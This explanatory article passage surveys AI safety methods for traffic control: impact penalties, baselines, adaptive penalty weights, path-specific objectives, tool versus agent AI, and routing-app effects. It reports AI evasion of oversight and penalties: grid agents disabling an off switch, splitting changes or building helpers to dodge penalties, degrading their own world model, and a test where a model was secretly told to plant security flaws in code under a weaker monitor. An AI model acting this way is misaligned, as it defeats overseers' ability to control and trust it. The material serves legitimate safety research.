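$R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Each $i$ is an auxiliary goal, which designers can generate at random. $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do on goal $i$ from now on if it started with action $a$. The top of the fraction adds up the changes in these abilities, and the bottom turns the sum into a share of the total.

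Random goals can help because serious damage interferes with many goals at once. A factory robot that breaks expensive equipment makes it harder to produce almost anything, probably including whatever its designers should have asked for.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch keeps abilities that it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. But AUP also discourages unexpected benefits. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a chemical plant whose controller finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide.

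### Early experiments

The first tests took place in grid worlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. In Turner and colleagues' five tasks, the agent had up to 20 moves and earned one point for completing its task. A hidden score also deducted two points if the agent caused that task's side effect: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back in danger, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The penalty for changing the world used 30 random auxiliary goals.

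With a perfect model of the grid, AUP got the best possible outcome in all five tasks, and as few as five random goals were enough for it to do so. Relative reachability got the best outcome in three tasks, and an agent with no penalty did in two. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five if it used their baseline and penalized gains.

Results from grids this small are weak evidence of how a penalty would work in a city. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. It concluded that impact measures needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from 100,000 steps of random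 exploration. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones. Its side-effect score measured how much it disturbed green patterns, which did not affect its reward. The table compares AUP with PPO, a standard training algorithm, used without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
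| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells. However, the researchers tested each agent on the levels it had trained on, and in a separate set of runs on the first task, just over half of the side effects remained. A cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting state, prevented more side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without random cells. In the task with random cells, agents trained with the cruder penalty usually earned no reward.

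### One decision at one junction

Suppose the district controller has three options at a busy junction. It can keep the main road's light green, give the side street a green light, or release a long queue towards the next junction, which would block the road to the hospital. The city has chosen three auxiliary goals: getting an ambulance across the district, keeping buses on time and letting pedestrians cross. The controller chooses using only the score for this one decision. All the numbers in this example are invented.

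| Action | Task reward | Ambulance | Buses | Pedestrians | Penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the green | 2 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Change to the side street | 3 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| Release the queue | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9/20 = 0.45 |

If holding the green counts as doing nothing and $\lambda = 5$, the scores are 2, 2.5 and 1.75, so the controller changes to the side street. Because of the penalty, it gives up a point of reward to keep the hospital road open. The pedestrians' gain from 5 to 6 also counts against the change, just as the ambulance's loss from 8 to 7 does.

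This only works for some weights. Below about 2.9, the controller releases the queue, and from 10 upwards it holds the green.

### What counts as doing nothing

For a traffic signal, "doing nothing" could also mean running last year's fixed plan or going dark. Suppose last year's plan would now switch the green to the side street, and going dark would reduce the three abilities to 3, 2 and 1. The same formula then gives very different penalties depending on which option counts as doing nothing.

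| Baseline | Hold the green | Change to the side street | Release the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the current green | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Run last year's plan | 0.10 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Go dark | 2.33 | 2.33 | 1.17 |

If the baseline is that the signals go dark, the harmful action has the lowest penalty, because it leaves the district closest to the chaos that unlit signals would cause. With $\lambda = 5$, the controller would release the queue.

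Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar problem with a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so a penalty measured against that crash won't discourage spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues conclude that designers need a safe baseline before they can use impact measures for tasks that require continuous control, and call this an open problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentioned the difficulty of choosing a baseline in 2016, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes inaction as the usual choice.

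Traffic engineers are better placed than most to choose a baseline for these penalties, because they already have a stored timing plan that is reasonably safe. That plan is a much better baseline than a junction with its signals off, although it may be a poor one after a road closes or if it has always been bad for pedestrians.

### Interference and offsetting

Designers also have to choose a baseline for the comparison. If the baseline is the world as it was when the system started, the system has an incentive to prevent changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a grid world where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone. With a penalty based on relative reachability or attainable utility, and the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt to keep the customer from eating it.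 A traffic controller installed on a quiet Sunday night might count Monday's commuter traffic as a change and hold the commuters at the edge of the district.

The fix is to compare the world with how it would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in both cases, so the agent no longer has a reason to interfere. This worked in the tests but caused offsetting, in which the agent undoes the benefits of its own task. In another grid, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it could fall and break. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, since the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. A controller that had prevented a traffic jam would likewise lower its penalty by letting the jam form afterwards.

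The stepwise baseline removes this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, leaving it alone has no penalty. In the vase test, this baseline prevented offsetting with every measure.

However, some offsetting is useful. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, in case the wind knocks over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty. In the district, a controller that stops traffic for an ambulance should clear the resulting queue afterwards.

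Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal diagram to protect the task's consequences while letting the agent reverse its other effects. This is plausible for a task with a clear end, like rescuing a vase, but they have no general version for tasks that earn rewards continuously, such as signal control. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a short sequence of actions at a time and compares the whole sequence with inaction. The agent could then close a door it had just opened, but would have no reason to reverse changes from long ago, which people may have come to rely on.

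In both the sushi and vase tests, an agent with no penalty did well, and a badly designed penalty made the agent do worse. Krakovna and colleagues also used the hidden score to choose each penalty's weight, and real designers wouldn't have that score.

### Delayed effects and small steps

A stepwise baseline can miss effects that arrive later. In the off-switch test, the agent had two steps in which to disable the switch. If it did nothing at the first step, it could still disable the switch at the second, so waiting looked almost the same as disabling it immediately. If the auxiliary goal gives a point for every step the agent stays on, and the discount is 0.996, disabling the switch immediately has a penalty of 1 instead of 250. AUP without a model of the grid failed this test.

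Rollouts fix this by simulating several steps after each option before comparing them. With rollouts, AUP left the switch alone. But these simulations assume that the agent does nothing after its first action, so an agent considering a jump can't plan its landing. For the district, the simulation would work better if it assumed that the signals followed the stored timing plan after the first action. If they did nothing instead, one light would stay green for an hour and jam the side streets, whatever the controller had done first.

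An agent might also try to reduce its penalty by splitting a large change into small steps. Suppose it has one auxiliary goal, and doing nothing keeps its ability to achieve that goal at the current level. Raising that ability from 1 to 10 in one step gives a penalty of 9/1 = 9. Raising it by 1 at a time gives 1/1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9, or about 2.8. AUP penalizes gradual growth in power less than sudden growth because it divides each change by the current ability, which keeps growing. Dividing by a fixed number, as the SafeLife version does, gives both routes the same total penalty if later penalties count in full. A limit on each step alone would not work, because enough permitted steps could add up to any change.

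### Helpers and altered beliefs

AUP and relative reachability both measure what the agent itself can do, so they may miss what a helper can do. An agent that would face a penalty for gaining power could build a second system to gain it instead. Naiff and Goel explain that this can avoid a penalty on increases in ability but not a penalty on decreases. However, relative reachability isn't safe either, because a powerful enough agent might do great damage while keeping all its own options open. Persuading a person to act could serve the same purpose as building a helper.

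Measures that describe the whole world, such as one that tracks billions of variables, don't have this weakness, because they count a change no matter who causes it. But someone has to decide which changes matter. If the measure counts physical displacement, a tiny shift in the Earth's orbit could, over a billion years, outweigh the death of everyone on Earth. Nobody has shown in a realistic test that such a measure works.

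The agent also estimates its impact with its own model of the world, so it could lower the penalty by making that model less accurate. Naiff and Goel found little research on this problem.

### Choosing the weight

The obvious way to choose the weight is to start with one so high that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single step down may take the system from useless to dangerous. In the junction example, engineers who started at 21 and went down in steps of 10 would see the controller hold the green at 21 and at 11, then release the queue at 1. They would skip the range from 2.9 to 10, in which it behaves well.

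There may be no good range of weights for the penalty. Lindner and colleagues describe a plant whose controller is penalized for the total mass of its waste. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste, and another produces a larger amount of harmless waste. At any weight, the controller either shuts the plant down or prefers the toxic reaction, because the formula doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

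Systems that are sensitive to small changes cause a similar problem. A few seconds of extra green can change which cars stop at every later junction, so a detailed comparison would show large differences after any action. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities over many possible disturbances instead of two exact futures. The city could do this by simulating many days and comparing average queues, though this would take much more computing.

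In the grid tests, the agent never finished its task when the penalty weight $\lambda$ was above 1, because finishing ended the game and removed all its other abilities, and the penalty for that exceeded the reward. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues found that the agent stopped moving altogether at high penalty weights.

### Removing an incentive to influence people

A controller could lower average delay by making some trips so slow that people stop taking them. Forbidding it to affect people's travel would be impractical, because any change to the lights affects someone's plans. A path-specific objective instead removes the controller's incentive to reduce delay through those effects.

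Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply this to what they call delicate state: parts of the world for which a good reward is hard to write and which deliberate influence can easily harm. Political beliefs are one example. Leaving such things out of the reward isn't enough, since influencing them may still help the agent earn reward elsewhere. The agent has a reason to influence a delicate state $Z$ only if a causal path runs from its action through $Z$ to its score. Training therefore uses the score

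$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

where $a$ is the action under consideration, $\bar a$ is a default action, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate state that the default action would have produced. The action can improve the score in every way except by changing $Z$.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 drivers wait an average of 40 seconds under the current signal timings. A new plan leads 300 of them to stop driving, and the other 700 wait an average of 35 seconds. Under ordinary training, the new plan scores better. Under a path-specific objective, it is scored on how long the wait would be if all 1,000 kept driving, perhaps 55 seconds, so it scores worse than the current timings.

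The method removes the incentive to cause an effect, but the effect can still happen. A plan that really does shorten waits might also make a shopping street hard to reach, and this objective would neither reward nor penalise the loss of shoppers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but not when someone knocks it about. Proving stability is an open problem. Experiments also can't identify these effects beyond a single time step, so designers need a causal model of how people respond.

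### A weight that adjusts itself

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the penalty's weight while the system runs. They replace AUP's auxiliary goals with any set of overseers that can score an action, such as smaller AI models. The penalty adds up how much each overseer's score for the action differs from its score for a safe baseline action. After each decision, the weight changes according to

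$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm from the last decision on a scale from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm that the designers will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 1%, one fully harmful decision raises the weight as much as 99 harmless ones lower it.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm over the first $n$ decisions is at most

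$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough that the system always picks the baseline. If $\bar\lambda = 3$, $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a 1% target guarantees at most 4.1% after 1,000 decisions and 1.31% after 10,000. The proof makes no assumption about how situations arise, so it covers sudden changes in traffic. It does assume that the baseline is harmless, that the overseers' scores always distinguish other actions from it, and that someone observes the harm after each decision. The researchers extend it to noisy or delayed observations.

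In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. On about half of the issues, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, used ten calls to score each patch after seeing four random files from the project. The least thorough patch, which never contained a planted flaw, was the baseline.

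| Rule for choosing a patch | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of harm close to its targets, but it solved few extra issues for the harm it allowed. At the 5% target, it solved 7 more issues than the baseline but let through about 15 flawed patches. Four ways of choosing the baseline action all gave harm rates within 1.1 percentage points of a 10% target, so the rate doesn't depend much on that choice.

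Overman and Bayati also compared their method with fixed-weight AUP in a grid world where the risk of harming wildlife changed with the seasons. The agent with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed weight, at nearly the same rate of harm (22.9% compared with 22.5%). It acted less cautiously in the simulated winter, when animals were scarce, and waited less.

This method improves on guessing the weight, but it controls how often harm happens, not how bad the worst case is. The weight falls after every harmless decision, so during a long safe period the system takes more and more risk until something goes wrong. That may be acceptable when the harm is a queue that is slightly too long. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, where the first failure may already be catastrophic.

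### Whether a signal controller needs a penalty

An impact penalty adds no protection against extreme side effects if the controller can only choose among eight pairs of phases and a shield enforces the clearance times and maximum waits. The controller can't take the actions that the penalty would discourage.

The penalty could still reduce ordinary harm that the rules miss, such as the blocked hospital road. But once engineers have thought of that harm, they can add ambulance delay to the objective or write a rule for the shield, and both are easier to test than a penalty. Random auxiliary goals are useful only for harms that nobody has thought of. They would need a traffic model good enough to predict those harms, and the penalty might make the controller too slow to respond to real congestion.

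A penalty makes more sense when the system has too many possible actions for engineers to check, for example if it writes new timing plans for the whole city or changes the software that runs them. Comparing each proposal with last year's plan could then flag unusual ones for an engineer to review, which avoids having to find the perfect weight for the penalty. But if the system can also send messages, start other programs or edit its own model, it could get around the penalty, so the city would need to restrict those actions first.

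## Route advice and effects that pass through drivers

A city that doesn't trust software to run its traffic lights could use it only for advice. With Google's Green Light, for example, engineers accept or reject each suggestion. Navigation apps also only give advice, but they give it to millions of drivers, many of whom follow it without checking. Whether advice is safer than direct control may therefore depend on how many people follow it.

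### The case for tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of a safe AI. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was explaining why it didn't recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. He complained, among other things, that the institute assumed any advanced AI would be an agent and ignored the possibility that it could be a tool.

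According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user along with its likely results and the alternatives. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from such a program, because it has no overall goal that trickery would serve. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the execution, so he thought even a very intelligent AI could run as a tool.

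*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the essay, includes Karnofsky's answers to some objections. One is that a tool doesn't need to gather data itself, because it can treat its data as fixed and recommend that people collect more.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, answered that choosing what to tell someone is also optimisation. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that death is certain, and the patient despairs and dies. The prediction was accurate, and the disease is gone at no cost. Scoring the AI on results instead of accuracy would reward it for lies that bring about the desired result.

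Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the advice. A chess program's reason for a move is a search through an enormous number of positions, and a biologist can't tell by looking at a DNA sequence whether the protein it produces will cure cancer. He also did not accept that software naturally takes the form of advice. Cars adjust their fuel mix and computers reallocate memory without anyone approving the change. But he allowed, in a comment on Karnofsky's post, that tools might have some safety advantage.

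Route guidance is an easy case for Karnofsky. A driver can understand a route on a map at a glance, and if a 20-minute trip takes 35 minutes, the error is obvious. The format also leaves little room for persuasion. But drivers learn only about the route they took, so they can't check whether another would have been faster or how many other people the app sent the same way.

### Pressure to become an agent

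The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose out to agents, partly because agents are faster. If human approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall pace. The district's 20 junctions, each with two phases in a 90-second cycle, change phase 1,600 times an hour, so an engineer who had to approve every change would have 2.25 seconds for each. Approving a new timing plan every few months is much easier, which helps explain why Green Light can remain advisory.

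Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better because they can choose which data to collect. A navigation app learns how fast a back street is only if someone drives down it, so sending a few drivers there would improve its later advice. Gwern suspects that Google constantly runs experiments on its users to increase usage, and that their trips feed back into the advice, which would make Google Maps a "secret agent". That reasonably describes the company, the app and the drivers taken together, but it doesn't show that the route planner itself plans to influence anyone.

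Stuart Armstrong makes a related argument in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a tool for the best plan using the resources they have, the tool itself is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. A program that can only output a list of roads can't suggest this, but a language model that writes transport plans can.

The commercial part of Gwern's prediction has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI companies are deliberately building agents because customers want them. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalls guessing that experts had good reasons not to worry about advanced AI, and that the tool–agent distinction was a strong candidate for one of those reasons. He later concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise.

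Some researchers still defend a version of the idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that models the world and calculates the probabilities of answers to questions. It would have no lasting goals and could act only by giving these probabilities. The paper also considers how such a system might become an agent, through deliberate modification or by accident.

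Even an honest system of this kind could cause traffic jams. Suppose it correctly predicts that a back road will take 10 minutes. If thousands of drivers see the prediction and take that road, it will take much longer. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) explains why this is hard to avoid for apps that collect traffic data from their users' phones. These apps need a very large number of users to measure traffic speeds, and that many users are enough to change the traffic.

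### Braess's paradox

In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every driver's trip longer, even if the number of drivers stays the same. In the usual example, 4,000 drivers each take one of two routes from the same start to the same destination. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes $n/100$ minutes when $n$ drivers use it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes $2000/100 + 45 = 65$ minutes.

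The city then opens a link between the midpoints of the two routes, so short that crossing it takes no time. A driver can now take the first narrow road, cross over and take the second. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, so it is always faster than a wide one. Everyone therefore uses both narrow roads, and the trip takes $40 + 40 = 80$ minutes. No driver gains by switching back alone, because either old route would take 85 minutes.

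A navigation app can have the same effect as building the link if the link already exists but few people know about it. Suppose the app tells some drivers about it while the rest continue to split evenly between the old routes.

| Drivers told about the link | Their trip (minutes) | Everyone else's trip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
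| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

The app's advice is good for the individual driver in every row, since the link is always the fastest choice. With 500 users, the app slightly lowers the average travel time. But the other drivers' trips are slower from the start, and once everyone uses the app, its users are worse off than before it existed.

### Selfish and coordinated routing

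Routing is selfish when drivers each take their own fastest route, and coordinated when someone assigns routes to minimise total travel time. The price of anarchy is the total travel time under selfish routing divided by the total under coordinated routing. In Braess's example, coordination would send 500 drivers over the link, so the ratio is 80/64.7, or about 1.24.

The computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that this ratio never exceeds 4/3 if the travel time on each road rises in a straight line with its traffic. Two roads are enough to reach this limit. Suppose the first always takes 60 minutes, and the second takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. The second road is never slower, so selfish drivers all take it and spend 60 minutes. If half took each road, their trips would take 60 and 30 minutes, an average of 45, and 60/45 is 4/3.

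The straight-line assumption is unrealistic because delay rises steeply as a road fills up. If the time on the second road depends on the fourth power of its share of drivers, the best split gives an average of 27.9 minutes, and the ratio is 2.15. The theorem also assumes a steady flow, a fixed number of trips, drivers who know all the travel times, and roads whose queues never block other roads. It covers only drivers' time, so it doesn't limit other effects, such as noise outside a school.

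Coordination is hard because some drivers have to accept a longer trip. In the two-road example, half the drivers would take 60 minutes and the other half 30, and an app that assigned the slow road would soon lose users to a rival. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that current services optimise each request separately, because they can't make drivers comply and can't predict whether drivers will.

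Drivers may not settle into a stable pattern either. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, show mathematically that widespread app use can make congestion swing back and forth, as drivers leave a congested highway for a faster one, which then becomes congested. The researchers propose controlling how quickly drivers react to congestion.

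### What happens as more drivers use apps

Most of the evidence on real road networks comes from simulations. In *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management*, Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues (2017) modelled 27,500 vehicles an hour on the I-210 freeway in Pasadena, California, and two parallel main streets. With no apps, most drivers stayed on the freeway even though it was slow and the streets were fast. As app use rose, more drivers moved onto the streets, and at about 17% app use all three routes took the same time. This improved traffic on the freeway but put more on the streets, which have traffic lights and stop signs and were not designed for it.

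Cornacchia and colleagues simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, using real recommendations from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They raised the share of drivers following a service from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. The remaining drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random errors. At full adoption, traffic used 12–14% fewer road segments in Florence, 4–7% fewer in Milan and 10–14% fewer in Rome.

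In heavy traffic, low use of navigation apps reduced carbon dioxide emissions, but higher use often did not reduce them further. Rome's emissions were lowest when between 20% and 70% of drivers followed a service, depending on the service. At higher adoption, four of the six services raised emissions above the level with no apps, by up to 9.1% for Bing Maps. TomTom's eco-routing followed a similar curve, although it aims to save fuel on each trip. Results were better in Milan, where Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19–22% at full adoption. Google's own simulation of Salt Lake City, which Cornacchia and colleagues cite, found 6.5% less travel time and 1.7% lower emissions.

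The researchers repeated the test on an artificial grid to find out why the gains fade. When all the drivers travelled between the same two points, emissions kept falling as adoption rose. When two streams of drivers had to cross in the middle, emissions fell and then levelled off, as they had in the cities. Crowding at shared junctions therefore seems to matter more than the loss of variety in routes.

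In all three Italian cities, the apps moved traffic towards highways and other main roads, contrary to the common claim that they send it down side streets. In Florence, these main roads' share of emissions rose from 18% to 36%. This would harm people who live beside them. However, the researchers requested routes based on typical traffic, so the simulated apps couldn't reroute cars after an accident, when side streets are most attractive. The simulated drivers without apps also made fairly large random errors, which may have spread them over more small roads than real drivers would use. The Italian and Pasadena results may both be right, since the effect depends on where drivers would otherwise have gone.

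### Complaints from residential streets

Residents of Los Angeles began complaining about Waze, Google's navigation app, more than a decade ago. New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) reported a long line of morning commuters on Cody Road in the Sherman Oaks neighbourhood, where one resident had started moving his car out of his garage at 6 a.m. to avoid being trapped. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* lists more serious harms, including danger outside schools, worn-out roads and jams that block access to hospitals.

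Measurements are much rarer than complaints. The Los Angeles Times' *New traffic apps may be pushing cars into residential areas* (2015) reports that the city's transport department received hundreds of complaints a year but didn't know how many involved Waze. The population and the economy had also grown, so the department couldn't attribute the extra traffic to a single cause. Waze, which had about 2 million users in the area, replied that it spread drivers over many routes and had no data showing unusually heavy use of any one residential street. But a small share of Waze's users could still be a lot of traffic for a quiet street.

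Some residents tried to change the route advice themselves. *Waze vs. Residential Neighborhoods* (Brasuell, 2016) describes a man in Takoma Park, Maryland, who posted false reports of crashes and speed traps on his street every rush hour after nearby repairs sent traffic there. If false reports work, they probably just move the cars to a neighbour's street.

Towns can instead restrict who may use their roads. In January 2018, Leonia, a New Jersey borough near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour, but a state judge struck the rule down that August. Restrictions with a firmer legal basis do change route advice. Many Italian cities limit access to their centres, and Cornacchia and colleagues note that navigation services already account for these zones. But the zones didn't prevent traffic from concentrating on the roads that remained open.

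### Faster roads attract more traffic

Drivers also respond to faster roads by driving more, an effect called induced demand. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), the economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found that driving in US metropolitan areas increased roughly in proportion to the length of interstate highway lanes. A city with 10% more lanes eventually had about 10% more driving, so congestion hardly improved. Some of the extra traffic came from existing residents who drove more, and some from businesses and new residents.

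Better signals could have the same effect, since drivers care how long a trip takes, whatever made it faster. Suppose a junction can handle 2,000 cars an hour on the main road and 1,800 arrive. In a simple queueing model, the average delay is one hour divided by the spare capacity of 200, or 18 seconds. If better timing raises the capacity to 2,100, the delay falls to 12 seconds. But if 100 more drivers an hour then choose this road, the delay goes back to 18 seconds.

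There is much less direct evidence about signals than about highways, and the effect is probably smaller because new timings add less capacity than new lanes. The 100 extra drivers presumably benefit from their trips, although the neighbours get more noise and exhaust. A simulator that replays a fixed list of trips leaves out all of these effects, so it tends to overestimate how much delay a new controller removes in the long run.

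### Why the earlier safeguards miss these effects

These effects can all arise from permitted commands, with every green light legal and every recommended road open to traffic. A shield that checks the signals can't detect that commuters have changed their habits, because the signal model doesn't include commuters. The limit on the worst sequence of commands still holds, but the result of a sequence now includes everything drivers do in response.

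Limits written into the goal don't help much more. A resource budget covers what the system uses, but not the fuel and time that drivers use. A daily deadline removes the system's reason to plan for next month, but drivers who have found a faster road will still be using it then. A quantilizer, which would choose at random among good routes, might help by accident because this spreads drivers out. But Cornacchia and colleagues expect only a slight improvement from services that offer up to three alternative routes.

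An impact penalty usually compares one action with doing nothing, and one piece of route advice changes very little. In Braess's example, the first driver to use the link saves 25 minutes and adds 0.6 seconds to the trips of about 2,000 others, a total of 20 minutes, so the advice is worthwhile. The last driver to join saves only 5 minutes and adds a total of 40 minutes to the others' trips, but each of them still loses just 0.6 seconds. A penalty that ignores tiny changes would therefore allow all 4,000 recommendations. A penalty that added up every driver's loss would reflect the harm and work much like a congestion charge, but calculating it would require predicting where everyone else was going, including users of other apps.

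### What a city can do

The city first has to measure traffic outside the area the system is meant to improve. For the district of 20 junctions, that means counting cars on the surrounding streets before the controller starts and for long enough afterwards to detect changes in drivers' habits. It also needs counts from similar streets elsewhere, or it will struggle, as Los Angeles did, to separate the software's effect from general growth in traffic. *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (2021) argues for judging routing by several effects on a city instead of travel time alone. Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, argues similarly about fleets of self-driving cars, and wants designers to monitor and optimise proxy measures of the fleets' effects on the systems around them.

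A cap on diversion would limit how many drivers an app sends down a given street each hour. In Braess's example, a cap of 500 on the link gives the lowest average travel time, though drivers without the app still lose 2.5 minutes each. A cap on one app does little if its rivals send their users down the same street. Cornacchia and colleagues doubt that competition between services would spread traffic out, because the services all optimise for similar things. Turn bans, access limits and charges apply to every driver, whichever app they use.

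Introducing a system in stages helps only if the city measures its effects at every stage. In the Braess table, a pilot with 500 users would show a small improvement, while a full launch would add 15 minutes to every trip. Induced demand also takes time to appear, so a good first month shows little about the third year. The city should decide in advance how much extra traffic on surrounding streets would make it pause or reverse the rollout.

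Keimer and colleagues use Stockholm's congestion charge as an example of social planning in transport. In a seven-month trial in 2006, the city charged drivers to enter and leave the centre, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. It rose again when the trial ended. That September, after residents had experienced the city with and without the charge, a narrow majority of Stockholm's voters chose to keep it, and it became permanent in 2007.

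Most of the neighbouring municipalities that held their own votes rejected the charge. Their residents were among those who would pay to drive in, while people in the centre got the quieter streets. A city that lets residents vote on diverted traffic will face the same problem, because the result may depend on whether the vote includes the drivers, the people on the streets the traffic leaves or the people on the streets it moves to.

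## General-purpose models in narrow jobs

Most of the controllers described so far learned from traffic alone. Since 2023, researchers have tried putting general-purpose models, which can do many unrelated tasks, in charge of signals. The usual example is a large language model, which learns by predicting text from an enormous range of sources. The job is as narrow as before, but the same software could also write an email or find a security flaw in a computer program.

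### Language models as signal controllers

*LLMLight* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design in which a program turns the state of a junction into a written prompt that lists how many vehicles are queueing for each phase and how many are approaching. The language model writes out its reasoning and ends with the name of a phase, which the program passes to a traffic simulator. Lai and colleagues also trained a smaller model specifically for this job and reported that it did well against conventional and reinforcement-learning methods.

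Later systems mostly change how the model is trained or how its answers are checked. *DGLight* (2026) starts from Llama3-8b, a fairly small open model, and guides its training with a separate network's estimates of how good each signal phase is. *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a forecast of each queue and adds a second language model to correct the first one's mistakes, including made-up facts.

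*ProcessLight* (2026) addresses a weakness in training that rewards only the final decision. A model might misread the queue on a side street but still choose the right signal phase, and the training would then reinforce all of its reasoning, including the mistake. *ProcessLight* therefore scores each step of the reasoning against the actual traffic. This matters for safety as well as performance, because engineers may rely on the written reasoning to decide whether to trust the controller.

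The best-known claim of real-world use comes from *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a language model with 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone-class chip. The paper reports that the model manages signals for more than 55,000 drivers a day, roughly the traffic of three junctions that each carry 1,840 cars an hour over ten busy hours. It also reports that queues are over 5% shorter and that operators have half as much work. These are the developers' own figures, and ordinary variation in traffic could account for much of a 5% change in queues.

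*Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), a review, is more cautious about the field as a whole. It classes LLMLight as tested only in simulation and finds that established controllers still hold operational authority. It concludes that the evidence supports using language models to interpret incidents, suggest strategies, explain decisions and adjust settings within limits, but doesn't show that they control signals better than specialised methods.

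Speed is one reason not to let a language model control traffic signals directly. If a model takes 8 seconds to write out its reasoning at a junction with 1,840 cars an hour, about four more cars arrive in that time and the prompt is out of date. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) calls direct real-time control by a language model "problematic" because of this delay and because the model's answers can be inconsistent. In its design, a conventional or learned controller proposes the signal changes, the language model diagnoses unusual congestion and recommends adjustments, and a filter blocks unsafe actions. *Virtual Traffic Police* (2026) also places the language model above an ordinary controller, to help with unforeseen incidents.

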